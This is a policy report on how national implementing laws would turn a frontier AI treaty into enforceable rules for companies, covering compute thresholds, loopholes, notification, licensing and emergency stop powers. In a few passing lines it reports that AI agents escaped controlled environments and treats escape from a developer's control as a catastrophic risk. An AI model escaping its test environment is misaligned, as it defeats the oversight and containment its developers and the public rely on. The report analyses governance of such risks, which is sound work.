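# What national laws must contain for a frontier AI treaty to work

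## How a treaty duty becomes a rule for a company

A frontier AI treaty would be a binding agreement between states on the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train in the United States and a handful of companies train in China. No such treaty is in force, but researchers have published several drafts since 2023. Most would restrict or supervise training above a certain amount of computation, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers), and many would create an international organisation (the treaty body) to check that states comply.

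States sign treaties, but private companies train the models, on chips that they own or rent from other companies. Each state would therefore need a national law, called an implementing statute, to turn its promise to other states into a rule for the companies on its territory. If those laws differ too much, a company can move its training to the country with the weakest one, and the treaty then limits that company only about as much as that country's law does. Negotiators faced the same problem with chemical weapons, nuclear safety, aviation, bribery and money laundering, and much of the evidence on what national laws need to have in common comes from those regimes.

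### Why the treaty alone does not reach the company

A treaty works like a contract between governments. If a laboratory in one country trains a model above the agreed limit, the other parties have a complaint against that country and can protest, go to the treaty body or impose sanctions. They have no claim against the laboratory under the treaty, and its own government cannot punish it unless a domestic law gives the government that power.

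In some countries, parts of a treaty can apply directly in court, but this is of limited use against a company because treaty provisions are mostly about states. India gave parts of the Chemical Weapons Convention legal effect by reprinting them in a schedule to a statute, under the heading *Provisions of the Convention Which Shall Have the Force of Law*. The first provision begins "Each State Party to this Convention undertakes never under any circumstances" and goes on to list developing, stockpiling, transferring and using chemical weapons. A judge can treat that provision as law but cannot convict a factory owner under it, because it binds states. A conviction requires a provision that applies to persons, usually one that begins "no person shall".

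An implementing statute adds who has a duty, what the duty is, which authority enforces it, and what the penalty is for breaching it. For example, a treaty may require each state to report large training runs to the treaty body before they start. The state must first learn of these runs, so its statute must settle who has to inform it (the developer, the compute operator that rents out the chips, or both), what the notice must contain, when it is due, which office receives it, and what that office can do if a company sends no notice or a false one. Without that last provision, the office could not enforce the duty.

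### What the wording asks of national law

Treaty drafters can phrase a state's obligation in several ways, and the choice decides how much national law they are asking for.

A duty not to do something covers the state's own conduct. No ministry, army or public laboratory may train a forbidden model. A government can often comply by giving orders to its own staff, without a new statute, so the duty does little to restrain private developers.

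A duty not to permit something covers private conduct but lets the state choose how to control it. One government might pass a criminal law, while another might rely on licences or an informal phone call to the chief executive. States could also disagree about whether a government "permitted" a training run it had never heard of. On the stricter reading, it did if it had no law against such runs and nobody looking for them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 leaves less room for that disagreement because its parties must "prohibit and prevent". Under either wording, a breach usually comes to light only after a company has done what the treaty forbids.

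If a treaty requires states to enact a specified law, other states can check on the day it takes effect whether each country's statutes contain the required offence, regulator and penalty. This doesn't prove that anyone enforces the law, but it lets other states find a missing provision, which is a breach, without satellites or informants. That is valuable because a trained model can be copied in hours. The drawback is that foreign negotiators write part of a parliament's bill, which parliaments dislike.

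### Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, contains all of these duties. Its Article VII is the clearest model of a treaty that prescribes national law. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces the article's seven short paragraphs in full.

Paragraph 1 opens with a general duty for each state to adopt "the necessary measures" to implement the Convention, "in accordance with its constitutional processes". The second phrase lets each state choose its legal route, such as passing a dedicated act or amending its penal code. It does not excuse a state from legislating, because under the general law of treaties a government cannot normally use its own domestic law to justify failing to meet a treaty obligation.

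Under subparagraph (a), each state must prohibit "natural and legal persons" (people and companies) on its territory, or anywhere else under its jurisdiction, from doing anything that the Convention forbids to a state, and it must enact penal legislation to that effect. This turns the prohibitions on states into criminal law for people and companies, though the Convention does not specify how severe the punishment should be. Under (b), each state must not permit forbidden activity in any place under its control, which can include territory that it occupies but does not own. Under (c), each state must extend its penal law to forbidden activity by its citizens abroad.

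Paragraph 2 obliges states to cooperate and to give each other legal assistance, since a prosecutor in one country may need documents from another. Paragraph 3 requires them to give the highest priority to the safety of people and to protecting the environment. Under paragraph 4, each state must designate or establish a National Authority as its "national focal point" for liaison, and notify the organisation of it when the Convention takes effect for that state. The authority need not be independent, and the paragraph does not guarantee it staff or a budget. Paragraph 5 obliges each state to inform the organisation of the laws and administrative measures it has adopted. Paragraph 6 requires states to protect information they receive in confidence from the organisation, and paragraph 7 commits them to assisting its secretariat.

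Subparagraph (a) applies the treaty's prohibitions to companies, which can break them in the same way as states, but it does not carry over positive duties. If a treaty obliges a state to declare its factories or data centres, companies need a matching duty to tell the state about them, and a rule that forbids companies whatever the treaty forbids states does not create that duty. The Convention covers such duties in Article VI. According to a summary by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the Convention's treaty body, Article VI requires national measures to ensure that toxic chemicals are used only for peaceful purposes, and states with declarable chemical plants must adopt additional measures. A frontier AI treaty would consist largely of positive duties, such as reporting and admitting inspectors, so it would need an equivalent of Article VI at least as much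 as a copy of Article VII.

Even with such explicit instructions, national laws have come slowly. In 2013 the parties agreed on a minimum of seven "initial measures" for every state, including those with no chemical industry to declare:

- definitions
- control of listed and toxic chemicals, with reporting of transfers
- prohibited activities
- penalties
- reach abroad
- a legal basis for further regulations
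- a National Authority

According to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), 166 of the 193 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention had reported an implementing law by July 2025, and only 130 had one that covered all seven measures. The other 27 had reported no law. Yet 192 had a National Authority, which suggests that governments find it easier to designate an office than to pass a law creating offences.

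States report these figures themselves. In 2025 the secretariat asked every party for an update, and 136 replied, including nine of the 27 that had no reported law. Some governments reported less complete laws than in earlier years, which the OPCW attributes partly to poor record-keeping. Others could not copy all the Convention's definitions into national law, because their prohibition is in a general penal code that has no place for them. The Convention spells out what national law must contain, and the OPCW asks parties about it every year, yet after 28 years about two thirds of them had reported full coverage. For AI, such a gap might matter less at first, because few states host a frontier developer, but it would start to matter once a developer looked for another country in which to train its models.

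### What the draft AI treaties ask for

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), written at the AI company Conjecture, is the earliest of the three main proposals. States would undertake "to prohibit" the development, possession and use of systems above an upper compute threshold, and "to regulate" those between a lower threshold and the upper one. Any entity in the middle band would have to show that it follows appropriate safeguards, such as third-party audits and information security. Developers would also have to share evidence of dangerous AI development with the authorities, and states would have to protect whistleblowers. The only enforcement provision is a duty to take "appropriate measures". Articles I to XII, which hold the substance, specify no penalty and no national authority, though they assume both. Article IV, for instance, commits each state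 to showing that it can stop a training run before or immediately after it crosses the threshold. A government can lawfully do this to a private company only if it already has a statute and an office to apply it.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals published since 2023 and sets out its own, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Developing a model above a compute threshold would require audits of the model and of the company's information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The scheme depends on this power to pause, which would require substantial domestic legislation. An institute that now tests models with a company's consent would need a statute before it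 could order that company to stop.

The longest text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is a full agreement with commentary. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California that wants a halt to the race towards superintelligence. The first paragraph of Article IV combines the different kinds of duty. Each party agrees to ban training above the threshold, not to conduct such training itself, and not to permit any entity within its jurisdiction to conduct it.

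Scher and colleagues address national agencies and legislation only in Article IX. Each party must create or empower a domestic agency that keeps in touch with researchers, imposes penalties and sets up a secure way to report accidental discoveries. The penalties must be proportionate and must deter, and each party "enacts or amends legal statutes as necessary" to make them possible. These duties cover only Restricted Research, meaning work on better training methods or more efficient AI chips that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. For training runs and chips, the agreement's central subjects, the text contains no matching duty to set up an agency or legislate for penalties.

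| Element of national law | Chemical Weapons Convention, Article VII | Miotti | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on private conduct | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit |
| Penalty | Explicit, level left open | Implied | Explicit for research, implied for training and chips |
| National authority | Explicit | Implied | Explicit for research, implied for training and chips |
| Protection of whistleblowers | None | Explicit, without detail | Explicit and detailed |
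| Duty to send national laws to the treaty body | Explicit | None in Articles I to XII | None in Articles I to XII |

Without an explicit duty to punish, a reluctant government could issue guidance with no sanctions behind it and claim to have prohibited the activity. The other parties would then have to argue that a duty to prohibit includes a duty to punish, which a well-meaning government would probably accept. The gap in the last row of the table is the easiest to fix and perhaps the most damaging to leave, because states cannot compare laws they have not seen.

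The MIRI draft also leaves legislatures very little time. Within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, states must find every sizeable cluster of AI chips, move it into a declared facility and submit a register. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could take over private chips through eminent domain, with compensation, and they cite the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 as a precedent for binding American companies. But the United States passed that act about a year and a half after ratifying the Convention in April 1997. On that schedule, the deadline for the chip register would pass more than a year before any company had a duty to supply the data. The implementing statute would have to be ready before the treaty took effect, ideally as a condition of joining.

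Constitutions also limit what national laws can do. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how American courts might treat a domestic law against dangerous AI research. It concludes that a system for classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it is published, which American courts very rarely allow. It also argues that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, the trained parameters. Scher is also a lead author of MIRI's draft agreement. If the paper is right, the only part of that draft that explicitly requires countries to legislate would also be the hardest for the United States to enact.

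### The diplomatic position in late 2026

None of these texts is under negotiation. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI warned the UN Security Council about losing control of AI, and in the same chamber Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, rejected any centralised international control. Days later President Trump announced a voluntary accord with technology companies, who pledged internal monitoring of their models, a team to verify that monitoring, outside auditors and independent board oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion column in The Indian Express, concluded that self-regulation is now American doctrine. The accord has addressees and something like duties, but no public authority and no penalty.

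The United States and China have agreed on a mechanism for communicating about AI incidents and set a dedicated dialogue for November. Twenty countries, including Germany, Canada, South Africa and Singapore, and the European Union went further and called for keeping AI under human control, possibly through a global oversight body. The Indian Express noted that the United States, China and India were not among them. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), which summarizes a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, reports that more than 30 political leaders had backed an international AI agency by the end of October. LaForge and Orr want middle powers to make access to their combined markets conditional on testing and audits, and to bring a common agenda to the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. Their plan would also need national laws, and it could start without the United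 States or China.

Many observers think that arms control for AI will not happen, and they have good reasons. TRT World's *The limits of global AI control* points to mutual distrust and to the technology's dual use. The same model can serve a hospital and an army, and no state wants to be the one that held back. Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026) describes how Washington fears tying down American firms while China advances, and how Beijing has its own reasons to resist rules shaped elsewhere. Negotiations are also slow compared with AI models, which change within months. UN experts on cyber security first met in 2004 and needed until 2015 to produce eleven norms, all of them voluntary. Distrust is the strongest objection to promises that others cannot check, but they can at least partly check a published statute. The objection about speed is harder to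 answer, because even a national law that leaves technical details to regulations must first be passed.

That is an obstacle in the United States, where the federal government has so far acted on AI companies with tools made for other purposes. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how Anthropic had to cut off access to its latest models in June 2026 after the Commerce Department invoked export controls against it. Informal negotiations ended the restriction within weeks. The episode shows that the government can stop a company when it wants to, but another state could hardly accept the restriction as treaty compliance, since private talks were enough to end it.

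A dedicated statute would need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes there and 290 in the House. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, written after the November elections, Wiblin thinks that at today's level of concern the 60 votes are probably achievable but an override is not. The veto matters mainly for laws passed before a treaty, because a president who had signed a treaty would presumably sign its statute. Wiblin also sees signs that narrower measures, such as whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reporting, could win large majorities in both parties. Both measures belong in an implementing statute, and Congress could pass them without a treaty.

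## Defining which models and developers are covered

Every duty in an implementing statute depends on how the statute defines the models and developers it covers. A company can obey an incident-reporting law only if it can tell whether the law covers the model that caused the incident, and a whistleblower needs to know whether the law covers her employer. If two states define a frontier model differently, one national authority will receive reports on a model that the other has no right to ask about.

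### Measuring a training run

Most laws and drafts begin with the computation used in training, for which engineers have a simple estimate:

training FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments the model learns from. For each token, the chips perform about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how that parameter should change. Some models use only part of their parameters for any one token, and only those count toward the number of operations.

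Training a model with 400 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is almost five times the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 but less than half the 10^26 threshold in California's SB 53. The developer would therefore have to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure under the EU law, but would have no duties under SB 53 unless it had also trained a model above the California threshold.

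The formula is good enough to show which side of a line most models fall on, but it is too loose for a statute. For example, it leaves out the many attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It also doesn't account for number format. Chips can work with shorter, less precise numbers, and a developer could claim that an 8-bit operation is only half of a 16-bit one. *Article II* of the MIRI draft, in the version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, counts either the 16-bit equivalent or the total operations in the format used, whichever is higher. A shared definition needs a rule of this kind, or two states with the same threshold will count the same run differently.

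### The tests in current laws and drafts

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect in January 2027, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* have the same threshold. The governor of Illinois signed that state's act in July 2026, and it also takes effect in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

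All three states add a revenue test. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. SB 53 also covers smaller companies that train frontier models, although *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the revenue test as a condition for coverage. These smaller companies must publish a short transparency report, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But SB 53 provides civil penalties for breaches of these duties only against large developers, so the difference may be slight in practice.

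| Law or draft | Training computation (FLOP) | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^23 for basic duties, 10^25 for the strictest | The AI Office can designate a model below 10^25 |
| California, New York, Illinois | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties |
| Michigan H.B. 4668 (a bill) | None | Over $5 million of computing for the model and $100 million for all models in 12 months |
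| Scher and colleagues | Monitoring above 10^22, prohibition above 10^24 | Separate limit for post-training |

The limits in the last row are far lower because that draft is meant to halt progress, whereas the state laws mainly require disclosure. Scher and colleagues reason that nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous and that setting a limit too high would be the worse mistake. But many university groups could reach 10^22 operations. *Article II* gives the speed of an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, as 990 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, a server with eight of them would reach 10^22 in about a month. New York's act exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic AI research. This exemption matters little at 10^26, which hardly any university can afford, but the same exemption under the MIRI draft would let many university groups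 exceed the limit.

A capability test would fit a treaty's purpose most closely, since governments worry about what a model can do and care little about the electricity used to train it. But a developer has to train a model before anyone can test it. The problem is extreme in *Article II*, which defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, a capability no inspector could safely test. The draft therefore presumes that any unauthorised development beyond its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence.

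Yet a purely numerical test misses small models that turn out to be dangerous. Governor Newsom gave this as a reason for vetoing SB 1047, California's earlier and stricter bill, in 2024. The EU lets its AI Office designate individual models below the threshold. According to CSIS, an early version of SB 53 had a weaker mechanism. The attorney general would have reported on risks from smaller developers, but the legislature would have had to pass a new law to cover them.

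SB 53 offers a sensible way to choose between these tests. In its annual review of the definitions, California's Department of Technology must consider whether developers can know in advance that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on all three criteria, because a developer plans it before the training run and it requires chips that others can count. Revenue is easy to check in a company's accounts, but it does not necessarily track danger, and a military or non-profit laboratory may have no revenue. The best arrangement for a treaty is probably a compute threshold for all the basic duties, with a power to designate dangerous models below it. Revenue should determine only how much paperwork a developer must file.

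### Ways round a definition

The three American states count later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications as part of the original training run, so a company could not escape their definitions by stopping at 9 × 10^25 operations, saving the model and starting a "new" run from the saved copy. Splitting the work between two companies might succeed. Suppose one performs 6 × 10^25 operations and sells the half-trained model to another, which performs 6 × 10^25 more. The finished model is over the threshold, but SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power, and neither company has. Two subsidiaries of one group could do the same, because the statute adds up the revenue of affiliates but not their computation. New York's definition of "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert", which would cover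 partners who planned the split. A treaty would be safer if it required each statute to count all computation that went into the final parameters, whoever performed it, and to hold the company that finishes the model responsible for the total. Sellers would then have to hand over their training records with the model.

Heavy post-training of an older model is harder to deal with when the threshold is low. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24, both already above their limit. If the law added new training to the old total, developers could not train these models further even to correct a fault. If it ignored the old total, they could use almost another 10^24 FLOP to improve models that are already strong. The MIRI draft therefore classes any training of a model that existed before the treaty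 as post-training, with its own limit. National law should likewise add together all post-training of a model after a fixed date, because otherwise a developer could do ten runs, each just below the limit. The total should also carry over when others download and modify the model.

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model acquires much of the large one's ability using a fraction of the computation. None of the three state laws mentions distillation. Because the small model is a new model, the cost of training the large one does not count towards its total. New York's legislature tried to cover distillation in 2025. Its original bill, which Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) summarizes, had a second definition of a frontier model. According to CSIS, this definition covered distilled models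 that cost at least $5 million in computing, and concern about DeepSeek-R1 probably prompted it. The legislature later dropped this definition. CSIS thinks lawmakers saw that naming one technique was a weakness, because a developer could use another to build a small, powerful model.

That is a fair objection to relying on a distillation clause alone. Counting the teacher's full computation would also be a mistake, because it would cover thousands of harmless small models trained on a chatbot's answers. A better clause would require developers to notify the authority when they distil a covered model, and would treat the new model as covered if it came close to its teacher on agreed tests of dangerous capabilities. Models made with techniques that nobody has named yet would have to be covered through the power to designate models.

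The state laws mostly prevent developers from staying under the revenue threshold by spreading revenue over affiliates, because they count the revenue of any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares its controller. They still do not cover a laboratory that several large companies fund through minority stakes, if none of them controls it, or a start-up with billions in capital but no sales in the previous year. New York requires privately held large developers to list everyone who owns 5 percent or more, which would help an authority trace minority stakes, but only developers already over the revenue threshold have to file the list.

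The remedy is to count a developer as large if either its revenue or its spending on training, including any money or chips supplied by investors and partners, passes a set figure. New York's 2025 bill had a spending test, set at $100 million in total computing costs. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes how the amendment replaced this test with one based on revenue, which narrowed the group of large developers. The change made compliance easier for companies that operate in both states, but it shows that harmonization can also weaken a definition.

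The last way to avoid coverage is to keep a model for internal use. A company can use an unreleased model to write code, run experiments or train its successor, and the model can do damage if it escapes its test environment. Huijts, a lawyer at Geradin Partners, examined the EU AI Act in September 2026, after AI agents had escaped from controlled environments. According to PYMNTS's summary of his article, he finds that the Act generally excludes internal research models and pre-market testing, so its rules may not cover incidents during testing. The EU has the lower threshold, but most of its protection begins only when a model reaches the market.

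The American state laws do better here. In California, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that it intends to take over the compute threshold, whether or not it ever releases the model. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, which the developer chooses in California but the regulator must agree to in New York. But the public transparency report is due only when the company deploys the model, and smaller frontier developers don't have to submit a summary of internal use. A treaty clause should start the duties with the training run and apply them to every use of the model, including use by the developer's own staff and by outside testers. Otherwise, a government could fully enforce its law and still know nothing about the most capable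 model in the country if that model hasn't been released.

### Why a fixed threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of nine in two years, from 10^26 FLOP to about 1.1 × 10^25, for example. A model just above the EU's threshold could then do roughly what a model at California's threshold could do two years earlier, but California's law would not cover it unless the state had lowered its threshold.

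The threefold figure is close to a well-known estimate by Ho and colleagues, which Scher and colleagues cite. Their 2024 study of language models found that the computation needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. The 95 percent interval ran from five to 14 months, so after two years the computation equivalent to today's 10^26 could be anywhere between about 3.6 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25. The data end in 2023 and measure how well models predict text, so they are of little use for estimating the later gains from reinforcement learning. A treaty that automatically lowered its threshold by a fixed percentage each year would therefore depend on a rate that is not well known.

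A fixed threshold also becomes too broad as developers buy more chips. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above 10^26 and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The true numbers are probably higher, since many companies do not publish their training computation. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection of about 30 models above 10^26 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. By then most of them will be well behind the frontier. Whether a law should still cover them depends on its purpose. A disclosure law aimed at the newest risks could stop covering them, but a model that can help someone build a biological weapon does not become safer because better models exist. This is a reason to be much more careful about raising a threshold than lowering it.

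### Who should be able to change the number

If the number is in the treaty's main text, changing it normally requires an amendment, which governments must negotiate and then ratify at home. Every party consents, but the process can take years. If the gain is threefold each year, a new number that took three years to ratify would be out of date by a factor of 27 when it took effect.

A technical annex is faster to change. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows technical changes to its annexes without ratification, and its parties used this procedure in 2019 to add the Novichok nerve agents to the list of controlled chemicals. The MIRI draft also allows changes to its thresholds after the agreement takes effect. It gives overall control to an Executive Council that would at first consist of the United States and China, on the grounds that fewer members can act faster. Other states might not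 accept letting two governments redefine an offence in their criminal law. They would probably want at least a right to object within a fixed period, and companies would need notice before a new threshold applied to them.

National regulation could be the fastest way to update the definitions, but none of the three American states has clearly provided for it. New York's regulator can make rules to implement the act, but the threshold is in the statute and the act gives no express power to change it. California's Department of Technology must send its first recommendations on the definitions to the legislature by January 2027, and the engrossed Illinois bill (the version before final passage) provides for yearly reports from 2029 that may recommend updates. In all three states, the legislature would have to make the change. The EU is more flexible, because its Commission can amend the threshold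 by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states can block. Existing definitions also leave room for argument. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement California's SB 53, still treats which companies the law should cover as one of the state's early design choices.

For a treaty, the annex and national regulation work best together. The annex would set the highest threshold any state may use, and each implementing statute would require the national authority to adopt a new threshold by regulation within, say, 90 days. States would be free to set a lower one, but a company would gain nothing by moving its training to a state that was slow to raise its standards. The statute must also cover training runs already under way when the threshold falls. If the old threshold applied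 until a run ended, developers would rush to start long runs before each change. A fairer rule would require the developer to notify the authority immediately and let the run continue for a short period, after which it would have to meet the new conditions or stop.

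## Notification, approval and licensing of training and release

A statute must specify what covered developers have to do before they train or release a model. The lightest requirement is to publish a safety framework, the company's own plan for finding and reducing severe risks. A stricter law requires developers to notify the authority before each large training run. Some proposals go further and forbid a run or release until the authority approves it, or require the company to hold a licence that the authority can suspend.

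| Control | What the developer files | What the authority decides | When | What silence means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | A published plan, and usually a report on each new model | Nothing in advance, though it can act if the developer breaks the rules | Yearly review, with a report by the day of release | The developer goes ahead |
| Prior notification | Size, place, dates and purpose of a planned run | Whether to ask questions or object | Within a waiting period, if there is one | The developer goes ahead when the period ends |
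| Approval | A safety case for one run or release | Yes, no, or yes with conditions | Before the run or release | Approval or refusal, depending on the statute |
| Licence | Evidence that the company is fit to train frontier models | Whether to grant, change, suspend or revoke the licence | Before the first run, and at any time afterwards | A new applicant cannot train, but an existing licence continues |

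A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. For example, a developer might argue that its model adds little to the risk of cyberattacks by listing the skills an attacker would need and showing that the model failed tests of each one. Once the model passes those tests, the developer must instead show that its safeguards will hold, which is harder. Before training there is no model to test, so a safety case for a training run can cover only the capabilities the developer expects, its security, and the points at which it will pause training to run tests.

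### What existing laws require

CSIS compared nine frameworks for frontier AI, including six American state bills, the EU's Code of Practice and the commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit. All nine say that developers must write a safety framework, publish it (often with parts blacked out), assess each model for dangerous capabilities, and reduce the risks they find.

These measures all belong in the first row of the table. The developer chooses the level of risk it will accept, tests its own model and decides whether the result is good enough. California can penalise a large developer that breaks its own framework, but it cannot refuse a release. A company with a lax framework could fully comply. CSIS describes the four measures as a minimum common denominator. It cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 safety index, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive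 testing for capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism.

California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes that requirement. Illinois requires outside evaluation, but California and New York only ask developers to disclose whether they used it.

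The EU AI Act comes closer to prior notification. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The developer doesn't have to wait for a reply before training or releasing the model, though the Commission can later require it to restrict or withdraw the model. In the United States, an executive order of October 2023 required developers to notify the government of planned training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. According to CSIS, his June 2026 order only sets up a voluntary scheme for giving the government access to models before release.

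China already comes close to requiring approval for releases. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion have had to carry out a security assessment and file with the internet regulator. In practice, they wait for the regulator's clearance before launching. But the assessment focuses on content, and the rules do not cover models that a company develops and uses only internally. So neither the American nor the Chinese system would assure other states that they will hear of a dangerous training run before it starts.

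### Approval in the draft agreements

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how a country could tighten its controls in phases. Companies would first notify the government of planned frontier training runs. Later they would submit a risk assessment, perhaps a safety case like those for nuclear power plants. Eventually they might need the regulator's approval for each run, as is already required for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. The regulator could also use independent tests to decide whether to allow a model's release, and could ask for more safeguards or further training. A run should not go ahead unless the regulator is assured that its risks are low enough.

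Article IV of the MIRI draft would require a state to report any training run above the monitoring threshold to the treaty body and get approval before the run starts. The report must include all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. An American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the facility, must approve the run in writing, and either can refuse or demand changes. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list. During training, the treaty body can ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if it sees worrying capabilities or behaviour.

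Scher and colleagues' draft treaty sets no time limit for the inspectors, so a developer cannot start a run until they approve it in writing, however long they take. The treaty body can create exceptions with a presumption of approval for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, but Article IV doesn't specify how long a developer must wait before relying on that presumption. A French company could have its own government's support and still need approval from two foreign inspectors, whose decision it probably could not challenge in a French court. France's statute would have to make the inspectors' approval a requirement under French law and provide some way to contest a refusal.

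The Conditional AI Safety Treaty is less explicit about approval. AI safety institutes would test a model at intervals during its development and could require a safety case. Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes "should be convinced" that a model poses no unacceptable risk, and that states should ensure a pause if an institute determines that the risk is unacceptable. These two rules conflict when the tests are inconclusive. The developer should stop under the first rule, because the institute is not yet convinced, but can continue under the second, because the institute has not found an unacceptable risk. Two countries could therefore adopt different rules and both believe that they had implemented the treaty.

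### Licences and the power to stop a run

The best treaty precedent for licensing is Article 7 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996. It requires each party to have a legislative and regulatory framework with national safety requirements, a licensing system, and a prohibition on operating a nuclear installation without a licence. The framework must also provide for inspection and enforcement, including the suspension, modification or revocation of licences. The article sets out these requirements in a few lines and leaves the technical standards and the form of the licence to each state.

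Article 7 sets no deadline for deciding on an application, which matters little for reactors. A power station takes years to build and supplies the region around it, so its owner cannot move it to a country with a faster regulator and keep the same customers. An AI developer can often do roughly that by training on rented chips abroad and serving users over the internet. If a frontier AI treaty copied Article 7 word for word, every party would have a licensing law, but developers could still look for the one that was easiest to satisfy.

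Licensing lets an authority suspend all of a company's frontier training at once if the company hides a bad test result. An authority that only approves individual runs may have to wait for the company's next application. A licence is also simple for cloud providers to check. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Trager and others under which providers could refuse to serve developers that have no licence to train above a threshold.

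The FRONTIER Act, the main bill before the US House of Representatives, would license the independent organisations that assess the largest developers, but not the developers themselves. Large developers would publish a safety framework, and all frontier developers would publish a report before or when they deploy a new model. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill in July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee.

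The US Secretary of Commerce could still suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use on finding an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, unless the Secretary renewed it on a fresh finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing. Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, a paused run stays paused until the treaty body considers it safe to continue.

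Other American proposals differ on who could stop a model. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports on a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a bill circulated by Anthropic, under which only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

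An emergency power is useful but a poor substitute for approval. The government must first learn of the danger, and the summary of the FRONTIER Act lists no duty to notify it before a particular training run starts. The government must then prove that catastrophe is close, perhaps with evidence that only the developer holds. It may also act too late. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the export controls of June 2026 interrupted access to two Anthropic models from 12 June to 1 July, but those models had already been trained. A treaty on training is meant to let governments act earlier.

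### When the authority misses its deadline

In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law, which no legislature has adopted. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reviewed the blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. The law would require the most capable models to undergo an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block the release. The developer would publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

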